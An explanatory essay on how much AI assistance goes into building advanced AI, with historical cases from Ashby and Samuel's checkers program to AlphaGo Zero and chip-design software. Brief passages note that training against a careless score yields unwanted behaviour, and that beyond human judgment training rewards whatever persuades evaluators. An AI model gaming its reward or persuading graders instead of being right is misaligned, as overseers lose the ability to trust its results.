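# Developing advanced AI with and without AI assistance

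## What work goes into building an advanced AI system, and what counts as AI assistance?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of improving AI systems. It includes finding ideas, writing code, gathering data, running experiments, training and testing models, and maintaining the computers they run on. For most of the field's history, people did all of this with ordinary software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now also use their existing AI systems to help build the next ones. This raises the question of whether human researchers could build an advanced AI system, perhaps even one smarter than themselves, without help from AI.

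The most workable definition of AI assistance is any use of a trained model in AI research, as opposed to software that follows rules people wrote. If the term covered every machine that takes over a piece of mental work, nobody would have built a modern AI system without it, because programmers stopped writing raw machine instructions by hand decades ago. If it covered only systems that write and run code on their own, nearly everything companies released before 2025 would count as unaided work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a definition slightly narrower than the first, counting only uses that accelerate progress. It seems better to leave that condition out, since whether a given use saves any time has to be measured.

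### The making of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Its core is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, a program feeds it data, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. People build everything around this training loop rather than choosing the weights by hand.

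Someone first has to decide what to try. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give varied examples of research ideas: how a system might behave on a new test, whether some technique might improve performance, what causes a particular behaviour. Having ideas is easy, but testing them takes computing time, so researchers argue over which ones deserve it and somebody divides it up. The ability to choose well is called research judgment, or research taste. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark describe it as picking the problems worth working on, telling sound results from doubtful ones, and recognising when a line of work is leading nowhere.

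Engineers then turn the idea into a program. They write the code that defines the network, feeds it data and spreads the computation over thousands of chips, and they spend much of their time finding out why some of it fails. Toner and colleagues assign this work to research engineers. In their account, research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and try to explain unexpected results, though the two jobs overlap in practice.

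A large language model learns from far more text than any team could read. People choose the sources, write programs to remove duplicates and junk, set the proportions of prose, code and mathematics, and check samples to see whether the filters worked as intended. For the later stages of training, they also write example answers and build practice environments, which are simulated tasks that are scored automatically.

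Full-scale training costs too much to repeat for every idea, so researchers test ideas on small models first. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new way of ordering the data will help. She trains two small networks that differ only in that respect and compares their errors on text that neither was trained on. She repeats this at a few larger sizes to see whether the gain grows or shrinks. Then she has to guess whether it will hold at full scale, which takes a lot of research judgment.

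Pre-training is the first and largest stage of the real run. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, across all of the broad data, and the training program corrects the weights as it goes. This can take weeks or months. Staff watch the run and step in when needed. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tries to list every task in AI research. Its list includes catching problems in a run as they emerge and bringing the run back to a healthy course. Chan and colleagues add that monitoring a large run can be tricky and involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

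Post-training, the later stages of training, shapes the model's skills and behaviour, turning a text predictor into a system that answers questions and writes working programs. In one method, people supply example answers and the network learns to imitate them. In another, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to a high score. People choose the tasks and define the score. Defining the score is difficult because training against a careless one produces behaviour nobody wanted.

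Staff evaluate the model throughout development. They write benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), test for dangerous abilities, read samples of the model's output, and decide whether an apparent improvement is real and whether the model is fit to release.

All of this work depends on chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* divides the inputs to AI into computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy, and lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend. Hardware engineers design the chips using design tools, programs that carry out part of an engineering design. Operations staff keep clusters of chips working and in use, and restart them quickly after a failure. Toner and colleagues count chip design and manufacture as AI research to the extent that it improves AI. They mention fundraising, hiring and managing office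 space separately, as functions that the work depends on.

These stages make a convenient tour, but real projects do not run through them in order. Epoch AI considered sorting its tasks by stage and decided against it: writing code for experiments, for one, would turn up under every heading, and actual training is much messier than "pre-training, then post-training". It sorted more than sixty tasks by activity instead, under the headings decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. (The O\*NET of the title is the American database that describes about a thousand occupations task by task. Epoch AI found its entries on computer research far too vague to be of use.)

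### Five degrees of machine help

A machine can take part in any of these activities, and how much a person leaves to it varies enormously.

Ordinary software is at the low end. A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a chip can execute. It saves a lot of labour, but it follows rules people wrote, and the programmer still decides what the finished program will do. Chan and colleagues use programming languages as a hopeful analogy for AI help, since higher-level languages let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. The program that adjusts a network's weights during training is also at this level. It applies a rule that people wrote, so training a network does not in itself count as AI assistance.

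AI assistance begins when developers use a trained model to help build a new system. A team that wants to clean a huge collection of web pages can describe what a useful page looks like, have an existing model score every page, and keep the best. Developers also have models grade other models' answers, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), which Toner and colleagues discuss. Nobody needs to converse with the model in these cases, and an outsider could easily overlook its role. Its work still counts as AI assistance because nobody wrote down the rule it uses to tell a good page from a bad one.

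An AI system that optimises for a fixed target has more freedom in how it works. Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases in its Claude family. It gives Claude some code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People decided beforehand what counts as better, and timing the code can confirm whether a new version meets that standard.

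A person directing an AI assistant can change its task from one minute to the next. For example, an engineer whose service has crashed gives the assistant the error trace and the documentation and asks where the fault began. She reads the reply, tries something, and asks again. Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of its security engineers working in a similar way. The engineer divides up the job, checks each part, and notices when the whole approach is wrong.

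The most extensive form of AI assistance is an agent that runs a project alone. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to write, run and revise code. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents built on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents did not run the project entirely alone.

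Epoch AI has a related scale, from 0 to 5, which it applies to one task at a time. At level 0, AI adds nothing. At level 2, it brings meaningful speed-ups, but a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At level 3, it does large chunks of the task under close direction, and at level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rates the company's research on this scale to show the public how much of it AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a level 5 system would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

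An AI system's autonomy is different from its importance to the research, though. A filtering model with almost no autonomy can determine what data the next frontier model learns from, while a highly autonomous agent may only clean up old code. A high average on an autonomy scale therefore doesn't show how much the research depends on AI assistance.

### Ability and speed

Smarter-than-human AI means a system that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. This is a somewhat lower bar than "superintelligence", which Toner and colleagues describe as AI far more capable than humans across all domains.

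People often confuse two common measures of speed. The first is uplift, which is how many times more a researcher produces with AI than without it. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines it through the researcher's total effective output. Someone who finishes in one month what would otherwise have taken four has an uplift of 4. Kwa points out that counting lines of code doesn't measure uplift, because coding is only part of the job. It is also unclear what "more" should mean, since a person can finish many low-priority chores quickly and add little value. A survey by METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, with value based on what a respondent's team or leadership would find valuable.

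Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

The second measure is acceleration: how many times faster model capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period, whatever the cause. This is the quantity in the title of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To compute it one needs a yardstick for capabilities, and the usual one is a capabilities index, a single score for a model computed from many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model assigns an ability to every AI model and a difficulty to every benchmark, choosing the values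 that best fit the published scores, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. The units are arbitrary, so what matters is the slope:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{index points gained per year now}}{\text{index points gained per year in the reference period}}$$

If a company's best models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, the acceleration is 2.

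Acceleration can happen without uplift. A company that suddenly buys far more chips may see its models improve faster even though no researcher gets more done in a day. A large uplift can also produce only a modest acceleration. As Cotra explains, researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, because testing ideas also takes computing power, and better algorithms are only one input to capabilities. A bottleneck is a part of the work that does not speed up and so limits the whole. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes half as long as before, and further improvements in coding will not help.

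"AI assistance" has a narrower and a wider sense. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR contrasts "AI assistance" with "fully autonomous contributions", but the wider sense includes both.

The "RSI" in that title is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next. The mathematician I. J. Good had this loop in mind when he wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, while other writers already see the loop's early stages in researchers' use of AI to do AI research. Under either usage, the improvement must be recursive, so building one better successor isn't enough if that successor is no better at AI research.

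### Three questions in one

"Can people develop advanced AI without AI?" can mean whether it is possible, whether it is practical, or whether anyone does it. Much of the confusion about it comes from answering one of these questions with evidence for another. For a bank that keeps its accounts by computer, the equivalent questions are whether clerks with paper ledgers could do the same sums, whether they could do them in time and at a price the bank could afford, and whether any bank still works that way.

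The first question is whether people could in principle develop advanced AI without AI assistance, given enough people and time, or whether something about the task or human minds makes this impossible. Answering it requires arguments and precedents from other kinds of engineering, because statistics on what researchers do today provide little evidence.

Whether unaided development is practical depends on how many more years, people and experiments it would take, and whether a company could sustain that effort while its rivals kept using AI. Uplift and acceleration are directly relevant to this question.

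Companies' own accounts of how they work are the main source on whether anyone still develops advanced AI without AI assistance. But a company that uses AI assistance does not necessarily need it. It may hand most of its coding to AI simply because that is cheaper, and a researcher who has not written a line of code by hand for months may still be able to.

The answers to the first two questions also depend on which kind of AI help is removed. Without agents, researchers would return to roughly the working methods of 2024, which included chatbots. Removing every trained model would affect much more, including the data, because people would need another way to filter the text and grade the answers that models now process in bulk.

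## Can people design a machine smarter than themselves?

In 2008, commenters on a blog post about morality by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, debated whether a human can design a smarter-than-human machine. One said this was impossible "by definition", but that a human could design a machine that designs one. Another called this "safe but uninformative", since nobody at the time could design a modern microprocessor without design software either. He wrote that people use smart tools to make smarter tools, and he expected smarter-than-human machines to come about this way too.

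The reply is sensible, but it addresses a weaker claim than the first commenter's. People cannot make most modern products with their bare hands, so we learn nothing special about intelligence from the fact that AI is one of them. The first commenter meant a limit on what any human mind could design. If such a limit existed, no number of researchers and no amount of time would overcome it.

### The regress

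The definition doesn't help him. "Smarter than human" describes what a machine can do and leaves open who made it. So the claim needs some principle behind it, and the natural candidate is that no designer can make anything smarter than itself. Pretend for a moment that intelligence is a single number, I. Let H be a human designer, M₁ the machine she designs, and M₂ the machine that M₁ designs. The principle then gives

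$$I(M_2) \le I(M_1) \le I(H)$$

and M₂ is no smarter than the woman who started it all. A longer chain of machines only adds more ≤ signs. The principle that blocks the direct route also blocks the detour, as another reader pointed out in the same thread. It works in reverse too: if a chain starts with a person and ends with something smarter than a person, then somewhere along it a designer made something smarter than itself. Once that can happen at all, we need a reason why it can't happen at the first link.

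The commenter could narrow his claim and say that the ceiling applies only to humans, which would at least be consistent. His reason was that a human could not know what superhuman intelligence is. When someone asked how the machine would know, he cited Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that Deep Blue did not "know" it was trying to beat anyone, but it could evaluate far more moves than a person could in the same time. I think he was right about Deep Blue, and that the example refutes his position, because people designed Deep Blue.

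A more charitable version has the machine start out stupid. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, allows that a system far below human level could in principle improve itself, or design successors, until it passed us, though he adds that it isn't obvious any such system exists. Nobody would then have designed the smarter machine directly. But a system like that would have exceeded itself many times over, so it is no comfort to anyone who believes in the ceiling. (Whether such a loop could keep itself going is a much harder question.)

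### The stoker and the sieve

In 1952, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, wrote a paper on whether a mechanical chess-player can outplay its designer. His broader question was whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby thought it could, although a famous argument for the existence of God assumes that it can't. The designer has to arrange for the machine to use information from its own experience, so that some of the finished machine's design comes from its surroundings.

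Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, answers the objection that a machine can do no more than its maker because it can select only what its maker built it to select. He compares this to a medieval engineer who knows about levers and pulleys and concludes that no machine worked by a man could put out more work than the man puts in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics, because the process has two stages. His muscles lift the coal into the furnace, and then the coal supplies the power.

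Ashby wanted to do the same for intelligence, which he treated as the ability to select. Producing candidate answers is easy, since a noisy vacuum tube will eventually emit every equation. The hard part is rejecting the wrong ones. So the designer should select something that will do the selecting, as a gardener picks a sieve and leaves it to separate stones from soil. In Ashby's example, a man who knows two plumbers makes a one-bit choice when he decides which one to phone. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

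Ashby's Homeostat is a better working example than the secretary, who relied on a directory that somebody else had compiled. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to settle at the centre. Whenever the needles failed to settle, the machine changed its internal connections, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until they did. Ashby had specified what counted as success without foreseeing which combinations would achieve it.

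The obvious problem is that the search could take too long. If a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each, trying every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, which is hopeless at any speed. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one per second. Ashby hoped that most real problems are closer to the second case, because they can be split into parts or because small changes usually have small effects. His argument refutes the objection in principle, but it leaves open how long the search would take for any problem we care about.

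### Learning to beat the programmer

Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) said that a chess machine might well defeat the person who programmed it, and that the designer could easily weaken its play again. Work at IBM later demonstrated that a program could beat its author. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after 8 to 10 hours of machine-playing time.

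The program judged a position by adding up weighted terms:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each x measures some feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is the weight given to that feature. Samuel supplied the rules, the candidate features and the knowledge that having more pieces is good, but he did not specify the other weights, or even whether they should be positive or negative.

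To find them, he had the program play as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same ones for the whole game. A score obtained by looking several moves ahead is more reliable than one obtained by applying the same formula to the current position alone, so Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got after looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had raised the earlier score and less to those that had lowered it. If Alpha won the game, Beta received its weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to keep it from getting stuck on poor weights.

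Samuel chose the program's goal, and the program learned from games how to achieve it. He noted that if he reversed the sign of the term for pieces, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's men, and would get better and better at it.

Beating its own programmer was a modest achievement for Samuel's checkers program. A program can do this without playing well if its programmer is not very good at checkers. Samuel rated one version, which learned mainly by storing positions, as a rather better-than-average novice. In a follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he conceded that the much improved program still could not outplay checkers masters. All the program's features came from Samuel's own list, because he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent them.

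### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, dispensed with the list. It plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero received no human games at all. Its training went like this:

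1. Engineers give the program the rules of Go and a neural network with random weights. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move, and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. To begin with, both are noise.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 short explorations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have looked good in the search so far. How often it explored each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because some looking ahead went into it.
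3. It picks a move using π and carries on until the game ends. The rules then settle the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. A training program adjusts the weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, it tries to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

5. The improved network goes back to step 2, where it makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to imitate.

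The only outside feedback the network gets is who won each game, as determined by the rules. At first it can learn little except from positions near the end of a game, where the result is only a few moves away. Once it can evaluate those reasonably well, the search can use its estimates to evaluate somewhat earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

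An engineer who barely plays Go could check every line of this procedure, including whether the program scores finished games correctly and whether the formula in step 4 has the right sign. She would still have no idea why the trained network chooses one opening move over another, and she would lose to it every time. The ceiling argument relies on the assumption that designing a thing means working out beforehand everything it will do. With training, people specify a process and a test of success, and they find out what the resulting system does only afterward.

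### Doesn't the complexity have to come from somewhere?

There is a more respectable version of the ceiling argument, which comes from information theory. The complexity K(x) of a piece of data x, in the sense due to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program p running on an input d produces x, then

$$K(x) \le |p| + |d| + c$$

where the bars mean length in bits and c is a small constant. In words, a program's output can't be much more complex than the program and its input put together. This is a theorem, so there is no use disputing it. A sceptic might conclude that a trained network contains nothing beyond what people put in.

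One answer is that a machine's knowledge can come from its input instead of from its designers. The input to a large language model includes a vast quantity of text by millions of authors, and the designers have read almost none of it.

That doesn't work for AlphaGo Zero, whose input was tiny. Anyone with its code and the seed for its random choices could, in principle, regenerate the trained network exactly, so the network is rather simple by Kolmogorov's measure. Perfect Go is also simple by this measure, because a short program could play flawlessly by following every possible game to its end, though this would take longer than the age of the universe. The measure ignores running time, which is most of what training and search contribute. They turn a short description of good play, which nobody can use, into a network that can pick a move in seconds.

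The objection also works only if complexity is a good measure of intelligence, and it's a very poor one. A network whose weights are set by coin flips is about as complex as a network of its size can be, yet it plays Go very badly. The theorem limits how many bits a computation can produce, without usefully limiting how well a network made from those bits can play.

### From one skill to general intelligence

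*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) considers a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, rather than at a single skill. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

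Good and the 2008 commenter both have machines designing better machines, but Good has people building the first superior machine, which is the step the commenter ruled out. Good's argument assumes that step and is about what follows. He thought people would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. That may be more than they need, since people trained AlphaGo Zero without having to work out how Go masters think.

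Chalmers argues for the first step in two parts. People first build a machine about as intelligent as an average human, then improve it until it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The second part relies on an "extendible method", which is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce geniuses. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, since beyond some point a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible. If a learning algorithm gets a system to human level, its makers can improve the algorithm or train for longer, and there is no obvious reason for the gains to stop at that level.

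One could object that humans are at a peak of possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to run out at our own level. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, though he admits he can't rule them out. I agree with him that either would be a strange coincidence. Evolution did not select for maximum intelligence, and the brain had to fit through the birth canal.

For the first part, reaching human level, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. People have some of both, so they ought to be able to do it faster. This is a good reply to the view that intelligence can come only from a greater intelligence, but I find it weaker as evidence about what people can build. Chalmers himself notes that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that we could never reproduce, or a great deal of luck. If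 it needed luck, we would still find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rare such planets are.

### What the games leave unproved

I think there is a strong case that people's own intelligence doesn't set a ceiling on the intelligence of the machines they design. Whether people can build a smarter-than-human AI is a separate question, and the game programs are much weaker evidence that they can than it might seem.

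*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) reports that computer scientists have compared chess to the fruit fly since the mid-1960s, as a simple, familiar subject for experiments that can teach us about more complex systems. But they chose such games partly because they are easy to work with. Samuel said he wanted an activity with definite, known rules, a clear goal, and some intermediate sign of progress, and he observed that many economically important problems lack such rules. Ashby had nearly the opposite complaint about chess. Moving a piece by one square can transform the value of a position, whereas in most natural systems small changes tend to have small effects. On his view, this may make chess misleadingly hard, even if it is misleadingly tidy in other respects.

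I suspect the biggest difference is how results are scored. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because the rules determined each winner instantly and automatically, and they did so just as reliably when the players were far better than any human. Computers can also score some other work automatically, by running a program against its tests or checking a formal proof line by line, and developers already train general models on such tasks.

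In other areas, people have to provide the score. The machine can still become better than they are, because recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. Many people can follow a proof they could never have written, for example. But this works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones, and past that point training rewards whatever persuades them. Research judgment is hard to score because it may take a decade to learn whether a problem was worth three years of a researcher's time, and even then nobody learns what would have come of the problems she turned down.

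## Could engineers design a modern computer chip without design software?

The 2008 remark that nobody could design a modern microprocessor without design software is true, but in 1970 a handful of people at Intel designed a microprocessor mostly with coloured pencils, knives and a slide rule. Chip designers came to depend on software over the next twenty years or so, and how that happened affects what we can learn about AI from the comparison.

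### Drawing the Intel 4004

A microprocessor is the central calculating part of a computer on a single chip. Its transistors act as tiny electrical switches and are grouped into gates that compute simple logical functions such as AND and OR. Intel's 4004, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. In *history of 4004* (1996), Faggin, Hoff and colleagues describe how they made it.

Federico Faggin joined Intel in April 1970 to run the project. Masatoshi Shima, an engineer from the Japanese calculator company that had ordered the chip, worked out the detailed logic in June and July. Faggin did most of the circuit design with a slide rule and graphs of how real transistors behaved. Intel could run a simulation program on a shared mainframe, through a teletype that printed ten characters a second, but the company discouraged Faggin from using the program because of the cost.

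Three draftsmen then drew every transistor and connection in coloured pencil at 500 times actual size. The chip measured 3 by 4 millimetres, so the drawing must have been about 1.5 by 2 metres. Workers laid sheets of red film called rubylith over the drawing and used it as a guide to cut and peel them, one sheet for each of the chip's six layers. Photographic reduction turned these into the masks that the factory used to print the layers onto silicon. People checked the drawings by eye, and according to The Chip Letter's *Robert Noyce And The Road To El Dorado*, Intel's co-founder Robert Noyce used to drop in and help Shima check them.

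The first 4004s arrived at the end of December, less than nine months after Faggin had started, but they did not work at all because the factory had left out a masking step. The next batch worked, apart from two minor bugs.

### How many draftsmen would a modern chip need?

This method did not scale. Lattin, who worked at Intel, wrote in *VLSI Design Methodology* (1979) that a layout designer completed five to ten transistors a day, including the time to check and correct them. He estimated that a chip with 100,000 transistors would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug. At ten transistors a day each, three draftsmen would have needed 77 working days for the 4004, so the rate seems about right for that chip too.

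NVIDIA's Rubin, a current AI chip, has 336 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA. At Lattin's faster rate, with 250 working days in a year, drawing them all would take

$$\frac{336\times 10^9}{10\times 250}\approx 134\text{ million person-years.}$$

At five a day, it would take 269 million. If each transistor took up as much paper as one did for the 4004, the drawing would cover about 440 square kilometres, nearly the size of Andorra.

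These numbers somewhat overstate the work, because draftsmen wouldn't draw the same thing twice. Lattin measured this repetition as the ratio of all the transistors on a chip to the ones someone had to draw. It was 1.06 for Intel's 8080 processor and 4.4 for the later 8086, and he thought 10 to 20 was achievable. Rubin is far more repetitive, with 224 copies of a calculating unit that NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor. If the chip consisted of nothing else, the draftsmen would have to draw only one copy, with 1.5 billion transistors, which would take 600,000 person-years. If repetition within the unit saved another factor of 20, this would fall to 30,000 person-years, or ten years for 3,000 people. That would be a very bad way to make a chip, but the Apollo programme employed far more people.

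So the drawing alone doesn't rule out designing a modern chip by hand. Checking the design is probably the bigger obstacle. A draftsman can't tell by looking whether a signal will cross the chip in time, and a wrong connection in the repeated unit would appear 224 times. The design would also keep changing while people drew it.

### What the programs compute

*Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) reports that the company could not keep up by hiring more engineers. Whenever a task became too painful, someone found a new method and wrote a tool for it. At each level of the design, Intel usually automated the checking long before the designing.

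Circuit simulation came early. The best-known simulator is SPICE, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Intel had its own version. The user lists the components, how they connect, and the equations that describe each one. For a point in the circuit with voltage v and capacitance C (its capacity to store charge), the program solves

$$C\frac{dv}{dt}=I_{\text{in}}-I_{\text{out}}$$

where the currents depend on the voltages at neighbouring points. It moves forward by a tiny step in time, guesses all the voltages, and corrects the guesses until the currents balance everywhere. Intel could simulate a few hundred transistors this way.

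The Mead–Conway method made later design software possible. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway taught designers to build chips from regular blocks and follow a few simple spacing rules, so they didn't need to be experts on a particular factory's process. Conway's 1981 talk *The MPC Adventures* describes how she and her colleagues tested and spread the method through university courses, including one at MIT in 1978.

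Gelsinger and colleagues credit Mead and Conway's textbook with inspiring a change at Intel as well. Engineers there simulated a description of the chip at the register-transfer level (RTL) instead of simulating its voltages. An RTL description is text, much like a computer program, that gives the values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. If the clock ticks slowly enough for every signal to settle between ticks, engineers can use this description to check what the chip computes separately from how fast it runs.

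Engineers still had to check the chip's speed. On the 286 processor, they found most of the slow paths only after they had a finished chip. They ran the clock fast enough to cause a failure, then lengthened one pulse at a time to see which one made the failure go away. Static timing analysis replaced this method. It adds up the delays along each path through the gates and reports the slowest paths, which set the chip's maximum speed.

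Logic synthesis turns the RTL description into gates. Much of the work is algebra. If + means OR and letters side by side mean AND, then

$$ac+ad+bc+bd=(a+b)(c+d)$$

With two-input gates, the left side needs seven gates and the right side only three. A synthesis program searches for rewrites like this, then builds the result from a library of gates whose layouts people have already drawn.

A placement program decides where each gate goes. TimberWolf, also from Berkeley, used simulated annealing. It starts with a poor arrangement, makes a random change such as swapping two gates, and recalculates a cost based largely on the total length of wire. It keeps any change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, it keeps it with probability

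$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

The "temperature" T starts high, so the program accepts many bad changes and can escape mediocre arrangements. T then gradually falls until the program accepts almost no bad changes. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that the idea seemed rather chaotic but the results were quite good. A routing program then finds a path for each wire, keeping wires that carry different signals from touching.

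Intel used synthesis and automatic placement for much of the control logic on the 386, which had 275,000 transistors. For the 486, which had 1.2 million, it linked the programs into a system that turned RTL into finished layout. Nobody had to draw the control circuits, but people still designed the arithmetic circuits by hand. The project depended on experimental code written by Berkeley graduate students. When the manager in charge asked Intel's contact at Berkeley whether the code would be reliable enough, he said yes, apparently mainly because he was proud to be on the team.

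Formal verification proves that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same thing. Testing can't prove this for large circuits because they have too many possible inputs. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. For the Pentium, Intel's program extracted logical formulas from the hand-drawn circuits, rewrote these and the RTL in a standard form, and compared the two. This removed the need to simulate those circuits. But the program could not detect errors in the RTL itself, and the Pentium became notorious for a rare error in division. Gelsinger and colleagues report that simulating the RTL still took more than 80% of the computing resources.

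### Tools made with simpler tools

People had to write each of these programs without its help, including the students who wrote TimberWolf. Intel built the Pentium's formal checker by combining its existing synthesis software with a circuit analyser it had developed after its trouble with the 286. The hardware improved in the same way. Intel's engineers deliberately developed the 486 on machines with 386 processors and the Pentium on machines with 486s. Using simple tools to make better ones, and then using those to make still better ones, is called bootstrapping.

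Compilers are an even clearer case. John Backus's team at IBM released the first FORTRAN compiler in 1957. They wrote it in assembly language, where a line of text usually stands for one machine instruction. Earlier programmers had written the first assemblers, the programs that translate assembly language, in machine code. Once people have a compiler, or any other way to run a high-level language, they can write the next compiler in that language. In 1962 Timothy Hart and Michael Levin at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp itself. They ran it on an interpreter, a slower program that carries out Lisp instructions directly, and had it translate its own source code. This produced a version of the compiler that could run without the interpreter.

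The two histories meet in 1978, when one of Intel's first RTL models was a FORTRAN program.

The 2008 remark is ambiguous about whether engineers could bootstrap by writing new design software. If they lost all their existing software and were banned from replacing it, nobody would design another chip like Rubin. But if they could write new software, they could get back to where they are now, and faster than the people who first did it starting with slide rules, because they would know what to write.

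### Following written rules

Chip designers need design software in practice, but the software carries out procedures that people specified, so it isn't a clear precedent for AI assistance. Even TimberWolf, whose layouts nobody could predict, followed its developers' rules for which changes it could try, how to score them and when to accept them. With dice, paper and an enormous amount of time, an engineer could follow the same rules by hand and produce the same kind of layout.

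A person could also work through a neural network's arithmetic on paper, but she would not find a line where someone had decided that a memory block belongs in the corner. A company that uses TimberWolf relies on a placement method that people worked out, whereas a trained network's method came out of training, and perhaps nobody can state it.

Chip designers therefore depended on software for decades without depending on AI assistance. This started to change when companies brought in trained models.

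### AlphaChip

Google announced a machine-learning method for chip layout in 2020 and published it in *Nature* in 2021. It now calls the method AlphaChip. It places macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. As *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes it, the system divides the chip into a grid and puts one macro at a time into a free position. A neural network chooses the position. When all the macros are down, conventional software places the much smaller gates around them, and the program calculates a reward:

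$$R=-(\text{wire length}+\lambda\cdot\text{congestion}+\gamma\cdot\text{density})$$

Congestion means too many wires in the same space, density means too many components in one area, and λ and γ set how much weight each gets. The network learns by reinforcement learning and gets a reward only at the end of each attempt, so it needs a great many attempts to learn which choices were good.

Google said that AlphaChip saved thousands of hours of human effort on each new generation of its AI chip, the TPU, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Other researchers doubted that it beat older methods. A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, reimplemented what it could and published unfavourable results in 2023. Google's researchers objected that the group had not pre-trained the network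 on earlier chips, and that a learning method will obviously do worse without such training. Communications of the ACM reported the group's reply that it couldn't pre-train the network because the training set consisted of 20 blocks from Google's own chips, which Google had not released. Nobody outside Google could therefore recreate the network, whereas anyone can rewrite TimberWolf from its published rules.

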